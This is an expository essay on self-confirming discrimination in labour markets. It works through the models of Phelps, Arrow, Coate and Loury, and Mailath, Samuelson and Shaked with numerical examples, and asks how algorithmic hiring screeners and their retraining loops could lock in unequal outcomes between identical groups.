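# Self-confirming discrimination in automated screening: can beliefs about groups lock in unequal outcomes in a shared labour market?

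## The question and the ideas it rests on

Self-confirming discrimination is unequal treatment of groups that persists because the treatment produces the evidence that appears to justify it. Economists have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly using the example of employers and workers. Their main result is that two groups with identical abilities can end up with different skills, jobs and pay because employers expect different things of them. The subject has become a practical concern since employers began using software that learns from past decisions to do the first sorting of applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that more than 90% of US employers now use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

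The process is a loop. A "screener" here is whoever or whatever decides which applicants go forward, whether a manager, a loan officer or a scoring program.

1. The screener expects less of one group than of another.
2. It accepts fewer members of that group.
3. Fewer members of the group find training worthwhile, or the screener observes the work of fewer of them.
4. The next round of data supports the expectation.

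A screener's low estimate of a group can sustain itself in two ways. People in the group may stop training, which lowers their skills. Or the screener may stop seeing them at work, so that nobody finds out if their skills are as good as anyone else's. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models the second case. Firms in the model use shared records of past hires to learn how a worker's characteristics relate to skill. With some probability, a large early error leads firms to underrate the minority, and as long as they then hire only majority workers, they get no new records of minority workers to correct it.

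### Four sources of unequal treatment

A low hiring rate for a group can arise without hostility, though hostility exists, and an observer can't tell the cause from the rate alone. Economists distinguish four possible causes: dislike of the group, accurate prediction, inaccurate belief, and a belief that causes the difference it predicts.

Dislike is the oldest of these in the economic literature. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, some employers dislike employing members of a group and so pass over workers who would have been profitable. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) sets out the standard objection, made by Kenneth Arrow, that employers without the dislike should earn more and eventually take over the market. Later models address this objection by including the time it takes to find a job. If some firms refuse Black applicants, a Black worker who turns down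 an offer faces a longer search, so she will settle for less. Even unprejudiced firms can then offer her less.

Statistical discrimination needs no dislike. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define it as the use of an observable characteristic, such as race or sex, as a proxy for something relevant that the decision-maker cannot observe, such as skill. Edmund Phelps gave the simplest version in 1972. An employer sees a test score θ, which equals the worker's true skill plus random noise, and knows the average skill μ of the worker's group. The best estimate of the worker's skill is then a weighted average of the two:

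estimated skill = w × θ + (1 − w) × μ, with w = σ² / (σ² + σ_ε²)

Here σ² is the variance of skill within the group and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise, so a noisier test pushes the estimate towards the group average. Suppose the two variances are equal, so that w is one half. Two applicants both score 70, but one comes from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. The employer estimates their skill at 65 and 60 respectively. These estimates are correct on average, but the employer still rates two people with the same score differently.

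A difference in the test alone can have a similar effect. Suppose both groups average 60, but the test is noisier for one of them, so that w falls to a quarter. A member of that group who scores 70 gets an estimate of 62.5 instead of 65, while one who scores 50 gets 57.5 instead of 55. The noisier test tends to lower the estimates of strong candidates and raise those of weak ones, even though the two groups' average estimates are equal.

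Employers can also hold false beliefs about groups. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which "workers" answered a set of questions and "employers" then named the highest wage they would pay each of 20 workers. The employers saw each worker's country, sex and age, along with trivia such as favourite drinks, but nothing about performance. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better (the difference was not statistically significant). A researcher who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have attributed the lower offers to dislike of Americans. But when asked, the employers wrongly predicted that the Americans would do much worse, and they shifted their offers in the right direction after learning the true averages. Economists have rarely checked for inaccurate beliefs.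 Bohren and colleagues found that only seven of 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten leading journals had tested for them.

In Arrow's 1973 account, employers' beliefs about a group create the difference in skills. Those beliefs determine how much the group's members can expect to gain from training, which in turn determines how many of them train. The groups can start out identical. Once the process has settled, the employers' beliefs are accurate, and measuring skills would reveal the kind of gap that Phelps took as given. Telling these employers the true averages would change nothing, because they already know them.

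### Equilibrium, stability and tipping points

Arrow's account relies on the idea that the same people in the same circumstances can settle into more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour as long as everybody else carries on as before. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives the example of a fictional bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. A depositor has no reason to withdraw money while nobody else is doing so, but is better off joining in once everyone else is, because the withdrawals will ruin the bank. Calm and panic are therefore both equilibria, and the bank's finances are the same at the start of each.

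A made-up rule shows how such a system moves. Suppose each depositor asks three others, picked at random, whether they queued today, and queues tomorrow if at least two of them did. If a share x of depositors queues today, the share tomorrow is

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

An equilibrium is a share of depositors queuing that stays the same from one day to the next, f(x) = x. The three equilibria are nobody, half of the depositors, and everybody. The middle one is unstable. If 45% queue on the first day, the shares on the following days are 43%, 39%, 34%, 26%, 17% and 8%, and the panic dies out. If 55% queue, the shares rise to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83% and 92%. Near one half, the curve f has a slope of 1.5, so any small gap from one half grows by about 50% each day. Near zero and near one, small gaps shrink because the slope is close to zero.

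An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. Here, calm and full panic are both stable. The halfway point is a tipping point, which separates the starting positions that lead to calm from those that lead to full panic. A push that does not reach the tipping point has no lasting effect, however often it is repeated, provided the system has time to settle between pushes.

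In a labour market, the share that matters is the qualification rate π, the share of a group that has the skill an employer wants. Fang and Moro describe the usual way of building a theory on it. The economist models a single group that can settle at a high or a low π, then adds a second, identical group. One group can then settle at the high π and the other at the low one. Economists call this an asymmetric equilibrium, in which identical groups are treated differently and no employer or worker would gain by acting differently alone. The best-known formal version is Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's 1993 model. Such models explain how inequality lasts, but they mostly attribute one group's being at the low point, rather than the other's, to history.

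### Self-fulfilling and self-confirming beliefs

A belief about a group is self-fulfilling if it becomes true because people act on it. Merton's labour-market example concerns American unions that excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Out of work after the First World War, and shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took the openings that employers offered during strikes, which union members saw as proof of their belief. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton reports that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. He gives no figures, so this is a historical argument rather than a measurement. He also defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation", but in the economists' models employers' beliefs need not start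 out false, and in an asymmetric equilibrium they can be true whenever anyone checks them.

A belief is self-confirming if acting on it never produces data that contradict it. Such a belief may be true or false. The concept comes from game theory, where *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) used it to relax Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is the best one given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are exactly right, even about situations that never come up. A self-confirming equilibrium keeps the requirement about actions but requires beliefs to be right only about situations that do come up. An employer who never hires from a group can therefore be wrong about how its members would perform while being right about everything that happens in the firm.

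Bad luck is enough to start such a belief. Suppose that 30% of new hires fail in every group, and that an employer gives up on a group if its first three hires all fail. This will happen to 2.7% of employers by chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and they will never collect the data that would correct their belief. An employer whose first three hires all succeed may overestimate the group, but will keep hiring from it and soon correct the mistake. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) built a model around this asymmetry and found support for its main predictions in an experimental labour market. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) found a similar pattern in the records of a large US retailer, where early bad experiences with Black hires led to a substantial and lasting fall in a manager's hiring of Black workers.

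The kind of news that a job generates also matters. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm can employ one of two workers at a time and rates worker A very slightly above worker B. In scientific research, where the news is mostly good (a publication, a grant), a short period without any lowers the firm's rating of A to B's, and the two then have equal prospects. A night watchman's job generates news only when something goes wrong, so each quiet night raises the firm's opinion of A, and B may never be employed.

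The obvious way to correct a false self-confirming belief is to experiment by hiring some of the people one would normally reject, but how well this works depends on who experiments. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example. Two countries compete for a foreign investor, and a world agency advises both to grant the investor a monopoly. When both do, each receives one unit of investment, with a combined benefit of 3 to the country and the investor. Occasionally one government refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other country. The agency's statisticians therefore see a benefit of zero where a country refuses and an average of 3.3 where it agrees, and they recommend monopolies. They draw the wrong conclusion from these isolated refusals, because if both countries refused at once, the investor would stay and the benefit would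 be 4 in each.

A single firm that tries hiring from a neglected group learns how its members perform now. If the firm's low opinion of the group was mistaken, this is enough to correct it. But if members have trained less because no firm was hiring them, the experiment will seem to confirm the low opinion, because only a change by many firms together would have led more of them to train.

### Where software acts in hiring

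Software can be used at several stages of hiring. Before anyone applies, it helps decide who sees a job advertisement. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that algorithms largely drive targeted online advertising. Recruiters also use software to find people to approach, which they call sourcing. Once applications arrive, software scores or ranks them, and it may also assess interviews, often on video. Someone who doesn't apply because they were never shown the advertisement won't be recorded as a rejected applicant.

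The scoring stage is the best documented. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software handled about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Employers sent applicants to the vendor's website to play 12 or 16 short games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, the vendor trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell two sets of examples apart, using data from at least 50 current employees in the role and random profiles from its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 separating "recommend" from "do not recommend". For the average position, 58.2% of applicants were recommended. The employer made the final choice but typically rejected the others.

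Retraining a screening model can create a feedback loop that a single round of training does not, because the new data include the results of the model's own earlier decisions. For example, an employer might fit a model, hire for two years from the people it recommends, and then refit it with the current staff as the new examples of success. Some of those employees were hired because of the first model's scores, and the people it screened out are missing from the examples. Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes exist only for the people who were accepted.

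The usual measure of unequal selection in the United States is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Across all pymetrics applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, the most selected group, for a ratio of about 0.90. Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidance, a ratio below 0.8 draws scrutiny if the difference is also statistically significant. The overall ratio passes, but when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, as the guidance calls for, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of tests.

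Averaging across positions can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose two positions have equal numbers of applicants from each group. The selection rates for the first are 42% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.70. For the second, they are 63% and 56%. The combined ratio is 0.91, which is much closer to parity than the ratio for the first position.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the employment commission's guidelines on unequal outcomes violate the Constitution. The commission plans to rescind the interpretive guidelines behind the rule, effective January 2027 according to a timetable reported by the law firm Ogletree. The ratio is still useful arithmetic, but it covers only people who applied, so it leaves out those who gave up on training years earlier and never applied.

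Whether the economists' loop can run through such software depends on two questions. The first is whether identical groups can diverge when they share one labour market. In Coate and Loury's model the groups do not affect each other, and Fang and Moro point out that the favoured group would lose nothing if the other caught up. Real applicants compete for the same vacancies, so one group's training may change what training is worth to the other. The second question is whether a learned model can play the role that the employer's belief plays in these theories. The employer in the theory holds an opinion about each group and acts on it. A classifier fitted to game scores may contain no variable for race, and it does not change until somebody refits it. For the loop to run through workers' training decisions, workers would also have to notice how the software treats people like them and change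 their plans in response.

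## 1972 to 1993: how an employer's belief can make itself true

The earliest formal theories of statistical discrimination treated an employer's view of a group as a way to save on the cost of information. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who must choose between eating at the hotel and eating elsewhere. A traveller who always eats out will sometimes miss a better meal at the hotel, but the rule is sensible if the traveller expects the hotel's food to be worse at least half the time and finding out about each restaurant costs too much. The employer likewise uses race or sex in place of facts about the applicant that would be expensive to collect.

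### Groups that differ from the start

In Phelps's model, the groups differ before the employer does anything. Besides a lower average and a noisier test, he considered a group whose skills vary more. When skills vary more, an extreme score is more believable, so the employer gives the score more weight. Suppose white applicants average 60 and Black applicants average 50, and the employer gives a weight of one half to a white applicant's score and three quarters to a Black applicant's. At a score of 50, the employer estimates the white applicant's skill at 55 and the Black applicant's at 50. At a score of 70, both estimates are 65. At a score of 90, the Black applicant's estimate is higher, at 80 compared with 75 for the white applicant.

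Phelps said he did not know whether most discrimination was of this kind. He added, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, objected that Phelps had not explained discrimination in the economic sense, which they defined as unequal pay for equal productivity. If two groups have the same average skill, Phelps's employer pays them the same on average, whatever the spread of skills or the noise in the test, because the losses of a group's high scorers are offset by the gains of its low scorers. If the groups' average skills differ, the pay gap reflects a skill gap that Phelps took as given. Aigner and Cain also found it odd to assume that scores were a better guide to the skill of Black applicants, since the Scholastic Aptitude Test had predicted college grades less reliably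 for Black students than for white students.

They also did not think that employers' mistakes could explain the gap. An employer who wrongly believes that white workers are more skilled will overpay them, and competitors who make smaller mistakes will grow at that employer's expense. The error could last only if every current and potential employer shared it. The wage experiment by Bohren and colleagues shows that people make such mistakes, but its participants did not face years of competition.

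Fang and Moro describe several further assumptions under which a noisier test can still lead to an average gap. Aigner and Cain themselves proposed one, that employers dislike risk and so pay less for workers whose skill they can't judge well. In Cornell and Welch's 1996 model, many applicants compete for a few jobs, so only those with the highest estimates succeed. A noisier test pulls a group's estimates towards the average and leaves fewer of them at the top. As the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that the group with the less noisy test takes every job approaches one.

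In Lundberg and Startz's 1983 model, workers also choose how much to train. They train in proportion to the weight employers put on their test scores, because extra skill raises pay only to the extent that employers trust the score. If the weight is one half for one group and one quarter for another whose test is noisier, the second group trains half as much. Workers respond to how employers judge them, but the groups end up with different skills only because their tests differed from the start.

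### Arrow's wage model

In *The Theory of Discrimination*, Arrow (1971) explained discrimination without assuming any difference between the groups or their tests. He presented the paper at a Princeton conference, and a revised version appeared in Ashenfelter and Rees's 1973 volume, *Discrimination in labor markets*. Phelps had remarked in passing that discrimination can perpetuate itself but had not modelled how.

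Arrow's firms have skilled and unskilled jobs. Anyone can do the unskilled job, while the skilled one requires training. A firm can find out whether a worker is skilled, but only by paying for a test. In Fang and Moro's account, the firm pays the skilled wage to workers who pass and nothing to those who fail, and competition drives its profit to zero. The skilled wage for a group is then

wage = output of a skilled worker − (cost of a test / π)

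where π is the group's qualification rate. The cost of a test appears divided by π because a firm has to test 1/π workers, on average, to find one who is skilled.

Suppose a skilled worker produces 10, a test costs 1 and the unskilled job pays 4. If half of a group is skilled, the firm tests two people for each skilled worker it finds, leaving a skilled wage of 8. If only a fifth is skilled, it tests five, leaving a wage of 5. Training therefore raises pay by 4 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Suppose also that in both groups half of the people can train for a cost of 4 or less, and a fifth for a cost of 1 or less. Either rate of training can then sustain itself, so one group can settle at a half and the other at a fifth, with skilled workers earning 8 or 5 for identical work. Borjas and Goldberg similarly conclude in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* that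 costly screening and different prior expectations can produce a wage gap between equally productive workers.

Fang and Moro point out a flaw. No unskilled worker should try for the skilled job, because they would fail the test and earn nothing, when the unskilled job would have paid 4. If only skilled workers apply, the employer learns nothing more from the group's average and no longer has that reason to pay the groups differently.

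### Coate and Loury's model

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) kept Arrow's loop but moved the discrimination from pay to job assignment. In the model, employers pay everyone in a given job the same and decide only who gets the better job. Coate and Loury reasoned that unequal pay for the same work flagrantly breaches employment law and is fairly easy to detect, while bias in assigning jobs is more subtle.

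The model has many identical employers, and workers meet them at random. Every worker can do the basic job. Everyone would prefer the demanding job, but only trained workers can do it well. "Training" covers any effort or expense a person takes on beforehand to become capable, from working hard at school to developing good work habits. This burden varies from person to person, but in the same way in both groups.

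Each person decides whether to train, knowing what standard employers apply to their group. The employer later sees the person's group and a test score θ between 0 and 1, but not whether the person trained, and decides whether to give them the demanding job.

The example market is an invented economy that applies this model with specific numbers. "Hiring" here means giving someone the demanding job. The density of scores θ is 2θ among trained workers and 2(1 − θ) among untrained ones, so trained workers tend to score higher. The employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 1 from an unqualified one.

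Start with the employer, who combines the score with the share of the group that is qualified. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an applicant with score θ is qualified is

p = π f_q(θ) / [π f_q(θ) + (1 − π) f_u(θ)]

where f_q and f_u are the densities for qualified and unqualified workers. With the example's densities this becomes

p = πθ / [πθ + (1 − π)(1 − θ)]

The employer gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one, so it hires anyone whose p is at least one half. This is equivalent to hiring anyone whose score θ is at least 1 − π. An employer who expects 60% of a group to be qualified requires a score of 0.4, and one who expects 20% requires 0.8. An applicant who scores 0.6 has a 69% chance of being qualified if 60% of their group is, but only 27% if 20% of it is.

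In Coate and Loury's general version, a qualified hire earns the employer x_q and an unqualified one costs it x_u. The employer hires when f_q(θ)/f_u(θ) is at least (1 − π)x_u / (πx_q). A higher π lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged.

Now take a worker who expects to face a threshold s. A trained worker scores above s with probability 1 − s², and an untrained worker does so with probability (1 − s)². Training therefore improves the chance of getting the job by the difference between them, which is 2s(1 − s). The job is worth 1 to the worker, and the employer sets s at 1 − π, so

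gain from training = 2π(1 − π)

The gain is largest, at 0.5, when the threshold is in the middle. It falls to zero at both ends, because training makes no difference if employers hire everyone or no one. Coate and Loury show that the gain rises to a single peak and then falls for any test in which higher scores are steadily better evidence of skill. They also found that hiring quotas can backfire for this reason, by lowering the threshold so far that the gain no longer justifies training.

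The loop can occur only if the test is imperfect. If the test were perfect, employers would hire every trained applicant and no others, so training would be worth the full value of the job to members of both groups. An employer's belief about a group would then make no difference.

In each group, 20% of people can train at no cost, 40% at a cost of 0.4, and 40% at a cost above 1, which is more than the job is worth. If the gain is below 0.4, only the people who can train for free do so, and π is 0.2. If the gain is 0.4 or more, those with a cost of 0.4 also train, and π is 0.6.

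An equilibrium is a belief that leads exactly that share of the group to train. In symbols it is a fixed point,

π = G(gain from training at π)

where G(x) is the share of the group whose training cost is x or less. If employers expect 20%, the gain is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is too small for the middle group, and 20% train. If they expect 60%, the gain is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and 60% train. Employers are right in both cases.

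| | Employers expect 20% | Employers expect 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of the job if trained | 36% | 84% |
| Chance of the job if untrained | 4% | 36% |
| Gain from training | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Share who train | 20% | 60% |
| Hiring rate | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| Share of hires who are qualified | 69% | 78% |
| Employer's profit per 100 applicants | 4 | 36 |

If one group is at the low point and the other is at the high point, the impact ratio is 10.4 / 64.8, or 0.16, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. A trained member of the group at the low point has the same 36% chance of getting the job as an untrained member of the other group.

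The group at the low point also faces a threshold twice as high, yet a smaller share of its hires are qualified. So few of its applicants have trained that many of those who pass even a strict threshold are unqualified. An employer who checked the performance records of past hires would find no sign that the standard was too harsh.

### The tipping point

Whether a group ends up with a high or low share of qualified workers depends on what employers believe at the start. The gain from training reaches 0.4 when π is (1 − √0.2)/2, or about 0.276. If employers begin by expecting 25% of a group to be qualified, the gain is 0.375, the middle group does not train, and employers find that only 20% are qualified. If they begin by expecting 30%, the gain is 0.42 and 60% train. The share jumps in a single round because 40% of the group has the same training cost. If costs were spread more evenly, the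 share would move step by step, as it did in the bank run.

There is a third equilibrium at 0.276. People in the middle group are then indifferent about whether to train, and employers' belief is correct if about 19% of the group train. But this equilibrium is unstable, since the slightest error in employers' beliefs sends the group towards 0.2 or 0.6.

Too much optimism also discourages training. If employers expect 80% of a group to be qualified, they hire anyone who scores above 0.2, so the gain from training drops back to 0.32 and only 20% train. Starting beliefs between roughly 0.276 and 0.724 lead to the high point, and those outside that range lead to the low one.

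A temporary event is enough to give two identical groups different starting points. Suppose a law bars one group from the demanding job for a generation. Training is then worthless to its members, and only the 20% who can train for free do so. After the law is repealed, employers correctly estimate π at 0.2 from the group's record and set the threshold at 0.8. The next generation would gain 0.32 from training, and again 20% train. The law's effect continues even if nobody is prejudiced.

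These results do not depend much on the example's numbers. Coate and Loury prove that there are at least two equilibria with some trained workers if, at some threshold, the share of workers who would train exceeds the share employers would need to expect to be qualified before choosing that threshold. The proof assumes that training costs are distributed continuously and that no one can train for free. The example market meets the condition at a threshold of 0.5, which employers choose when they expect 50% of workers to be qualified. At that threshold, 60% train. In the general model, the condition always holds if workers value the job enough, or if an employer gains enough from a good hire relative to what it loses from a bad one.

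When nobody can train for free, the belief that no one in a group is qualified can sustain itself too. Employers who believe this hire nobody from the group, so its members have no reason to train.

### Why employers don't correct the pattern

Coate and Loury's employers have accurate beliefs, so Aigner and Cain's argument about competition, which concerns mistaken employers, does not apply to them. Suppose one employer applied the lower threshold of 0.4 to the group at the low point. It would hire about 17 qualified people and 29 unqualified ones out of every 100 applicants, and would lose 12 instead of making a profit of 4. Workers would not train more in response, because they don't know in advance which employer they will meet.

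If a share k of employers lowered the threshold together, the expected gain from training would be 0.32 + 0.16k, which reaches 0.4 when k is one half. At least half the employers would have to accept losses at first and keep the new threshold long enough for people to notice it and train. After that, 60% of the group would be qualified, and the lower threshold would be the profitable one for every employer.

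An employer or outside observer who attributed the gap to inherent ability would be wrong. Coate and Loury think this error is common in real stereotyping, but their result does not depend on it. Even if employers understood the whole mechanism, no employer would have a reason to change its standards on its own. But an employer could try different standards and see how workers respond if its own treatment of them determines how much they invest, for instance in learning how the firm operates in the years before a promotion.

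Coate and Loury also left out some forces of competition. In their model, all employers hold the same beliefs from the start, and workers can't seek out employers who would treat them better. They acknowledged that it would be worth knowing whether a market would reach the same pattern if employers' beliefs differed at first and workers could choose where to apply.

A different contract could also undo the pattern. Employers could ask each applicant for a deposit worth slightly more than the job, which the applicant would lose if they proved unqualified. Untrained people would stop applying, and employers could safely hire everyone who did apply. Training would then be worth 1, and 60% of each group would train, whatever employers had believed before. But applicants would need the money for the deposit, and they would have to trust the employer to judge their work honestly.

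### Groups that could live on separate islands

The groups in this model are separable, meaning that each group's equilibrium depends on that group alone. Finding one group's threshold, gain and hiring rate requires that group's π but not the other's. Fang and Moro say that the two groups could live on separate islands.

This follows from how simple the economy is. Pay is fixed, and a worker's output does not depend on their coworkers. Employers also have enough demanding jobs for every applicant worth hiring, so giving one applicant a job does not take it from another.

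Group size therefore has no effect in the model. A group at the low point has a hiring rate of 10.4% whether it makes up a tenth of the workforce or nine tenths. Nothing in the model makes a minority more likely than a majority to end up there. Both groups could also settle at the same point, either 0.6 or 0.2.

Economists call the low point a coordination failure because everyone involved would be better off if enough people changed their behaviour together. In the example market, moving from the low point to the high one raises the employer's profit per 100 applicants from 4 to 36. For people who never train, the chance of getting the job rises from 4% to 36%. Those who train at a cost of 0.4 get an expected net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.04 at the low point. Each of them would have been willing to train if employers had expected the others to do so. But one person's training has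 almost no effect on what employers expect of the group, so nobody has a reason to train first.

The other group does not gain from this failure or lose if it ends. Fang and Moro note that this fits poorly with the many real situations in which groups' interests conflict. With 1,000 applicants from each group and one group at each point, employers hire 648 from one and 104 from the other, or 752 in all. If the lower group catches up, employers hire 648 from each, and the economy supplies an extra 544 demanding jobs with no effect on pay. If there were only 752 such jobs, and 60% of both groups still trained, employers picking the highest scorers would hire about 376 from each group, and the favoured group would lose 272 jobs.

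## 1998 to 2000: firms that search for only one group

In Coate and Loury's model, the two groups never compete for jobs. Mailath, Samuelson and Shaked (1998), in *Endogenous Inequality in Integrated Labor Markets with Two-Sided Search*, put both groups into a single labour market where the number of jobs is fixed and finding one takes time. They also dropped the imperfect test, so a firm sees exactly how skilled a worker is as soon as they meet. Firms are willing to hire from either group, but identical groups can still end up with very unequal outcomes because firms choose which group to search for.

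Mailath and colleagues interpret searching for only one group as building up a network of contacts who mostly belong to that group. A firm that fills its vacancies through its employees' friends and former classmates is searching in this way, even if it would gladly hire an outsider who applied.

### How the market works

Half of the workers are red and half are green. Colour has no effect on what a worker produces. Each worker decides once, on entering the market, whether to train. The cost of training varies between workers but has the same distribution in both groups, and it includes whatever the worker gives up by not taking unskilled work. Those who don't train go into a separate unskilled sector and play no further part in the model.

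There are as many firms as workers, and each firm employs at most one worker. Trained workers of either colour produce the same output, and untrained workers produce nothing. Vacant firms and unemployed trained workers search for each other at the same time. Workers search for any vacant firm, while firms can search for both colours or only one. A firm that ignores one colour puts all its effort into the other, so it finds those workers at twice the rate it otherwise would.

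When a vacant firm and an unemployed trained worker meet, they toss a fair coin to decide who proposes a wage. The other side can accept or go back to searching. The proposer therefore offers just enough to be accepted, which means a better offer for someone with good prospects elsewhere. Neither side can then leave for a better partner until the worker or the firm "dies" and the job ends. A newcomer then replaces whichever died. Mailath and colleagues admit that ruling out separation is a strong assumption, since a firm that lost the coin toss would like to dismiss the worker and try again.

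### The market when firms ignore colour

Mailath and colleagues study steady states, in which individual workers and firms come and go but the totals stay the same. Let H be the share of all workers who have trained, u the unemployment rate among them, and v the share of firms with a vacancy. V is the value of skill to a worker, and C(V) is the share of workers whose training cost is below V. Workers and firms each die at rate δ, and λ_F and λ_W measure how intensively firms and workers search. If firms search for both colours, three conditions must hold:

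H = C(V)

2δ(1 − v) = v × uH × (λ_F + λ_W)

2δ(1 − u) = u × v × (λ_F + λ_W)

Under the first condition, people train if skill is worth more to them than it costs. The second condition requires vacancies to open at the same rate as firms fill them. A share 1 − v of firms have a worker, and these matches end at rate 2δ because either the firm or the worker may die. Vacancies are filled when the v vacant firms and the uH unemployed trained workers find each other through either side's search. The third condition balances the flows into and out of unemployment in the same way.

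An invented case, separate from the example market, illustrates this numerically. The death rate is 1, so the unit of time is an average working life. The interest rate r is also 1, firm search is 1, worker search is 2/3, and a trained worker produces 100 per unit of time. Half of each group has training costs just below 8.51, and the other half has costs just above it.

If firms search for both colours, half of each group trains, 60% of trained workers are unemployed, and 80% of firms have a vacancy. The second condition is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 × 0.3 × 5/3, and both sides equal 0.4. Unemployment is high because search in this invented market is slow. An unemployed trained worker meets a firm with a vacancy at a rate of only 1.33 per working life.

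The value of skill depends on how soon a worker can expect to find a job and on what the job is worth. A job is worth the wages it pays until one of the partners dies, plus the value of being back on the market if the firm dies first. The worker has to discount this for the wait and for the chance of dying before a job turns up. A vacant firm makes the same calculation about finding a worker. Writing V_F for the value of a vacant firm and x for output, the coin toss leads to

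average wage = x/2 + (r + δ)(V − V_F)/2

so the side with the better prospects gets more than half of the output. Here a vacant firm is worth 3.19 and skill is worth 8.51, and the average wage is 55.3. That is an average of two very different results. A worker who wins the toss gets 93.6, and one who loses gets 17.0.

### Why equal treatment leads to one outcome

Mailath and colleagues prove that a market in which firms ignore colour has only one equilibrium. As more workers train, skill becomes less valuable, because each trained worker has a harder time finding a vacant firm and firms, which can fill vacancies more easily, can bargain harder. In the invented case, skill would be worth 10.87 to the first person to train, 8.51 if half of all workers had trained, and 6.63 if everyone had. More people are willing to train when skill is worth more, so there is only one point at which the number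 who have trained equals the number willing to train.

This model has only one point where a group can settle, so Coate and Loury's asymmetric equilibrium, with one group at a good point and the other at a bad one, is impossible.

The result depends on the number of firms being fixed. Mailath and colleagues mention a related model by Kenneth Burdett and Eric Smith in which firms decide whether to open vacancies. In that model, firms create more jobs when more workers train, so the market can settle at either a high or a low level of skill, even if workers are not divided into groups.

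### When firms look only for greens

Suppose every firm searches only for greens. At first sight, this seems self-defeating. If everyone still trained and wages were fixed, reds would find jobs only through their own search, so more reds than greens would soon be unemployed. A firm that searched for reds would then fill its vacancy faster. Flexible wages make the pattern seem even less likely to last, because reds with poor prospects will work for less.

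But reds can also respond by not training. If enough of them don't train, skilled reds become so hard to find that firms don't gain by looking for them, however low their wages. Whether the pattern lasts depends on which of these responses is larger.

With separate figures for greens (G) and reds (R), the steady-state conditions become

H_G = C(V_G)/2 and H_R = C(V_R)/2

2δ(1 − u_G) = u_G × v × (λ_W + 2λ_F)

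2δ(1 − u_R) = u_R × v × λ_W

2δ(1 − v) = v × [u_G H_G (λ_W + 2λ_F) + u_R H_R λ_W]

The first line contains halves because each colour makes up half of the workforce. Firm search counts double for greens and drops out for reds. An equilibrium also requires that no firm would do better by searching for reds or for both colours, a condition that holds automatically when firms ignore colour.

In the invented case, this second pattern is an equilibrium in which all greens train and no reds do. The last column of the table shows what a red who trained anyway would face.

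| | Firms search for both colours | Firms search for greens: a green | Firms search for greens: a red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Rate of meeting vacant firms | 1.33 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Unemployment among the trained | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Wage if the worker proposes | 93.6 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Wage if the firm proposes | 17.0 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| Average wage | 55.3 | 57.7 | 49.7 |
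| Value of skill | 8.51 | 11.54 | 3.55 |

Training costs about 8.51, which makes it worthwhile for every green and for no red. Firms are then right to ignore reds, because none are skilled. The wage gap arises only when the firm wins the toss. The firm can then offer a red as little as 7.1, and the red will accept because refusing means a long search.

Everyone's beliefs in this market are accurate, including firms' belief that no reds have trained. Firms also have a perfect test rather than a noisy signal. Such a test would break the loop in Coate and Loury's model, but it doesn't help the reds here because firms can apply it only to people they meet.

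### Preferring reds and not looking for them

Proposition 6 compares the two colours in any steady state of this kind in which someone trains. Fewer reds than greens train, and trained reds have lower wages and higher unemployment than trained greens. The firm keeps a larger share of what a red produces, so it would rather meet a red than a green, though it would much rather hire either than stay vacant. The abstract of the version published under the same title in the *American Economic Review* (Samuelson, Mailath and Shaked 2000) lists among its main results that firms "strictly prefer to hire minority workers".

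In the invented case, no reds train, so there are no skilled reds for firms to pass over. Suppose instead that a tenth of each group can train for free, another 40% at a cost just under 8.51, and the rest at a cost just over it. If firms search for both colours, the outcome is the same as before. If they search only for greens, all greens still train, but the only reds who train are those who can do it for free. Those reds earn 49.4 on average, compared with 57.3 for greens, and 80% of them are unemployed, compared with 50% of greens.

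A firm values a match with one of these reds at 18.2 and a match with a green at 15.6. But for every 1,000 workers, there are 251 unemployed trained greens and only 40 unemployed trained reds. A vacant firm is worth 4.05 if it looks only for greens, 3.11 if it looks for both, and 2.00 if it looks only for reds, so no firm has a reason to change its search.

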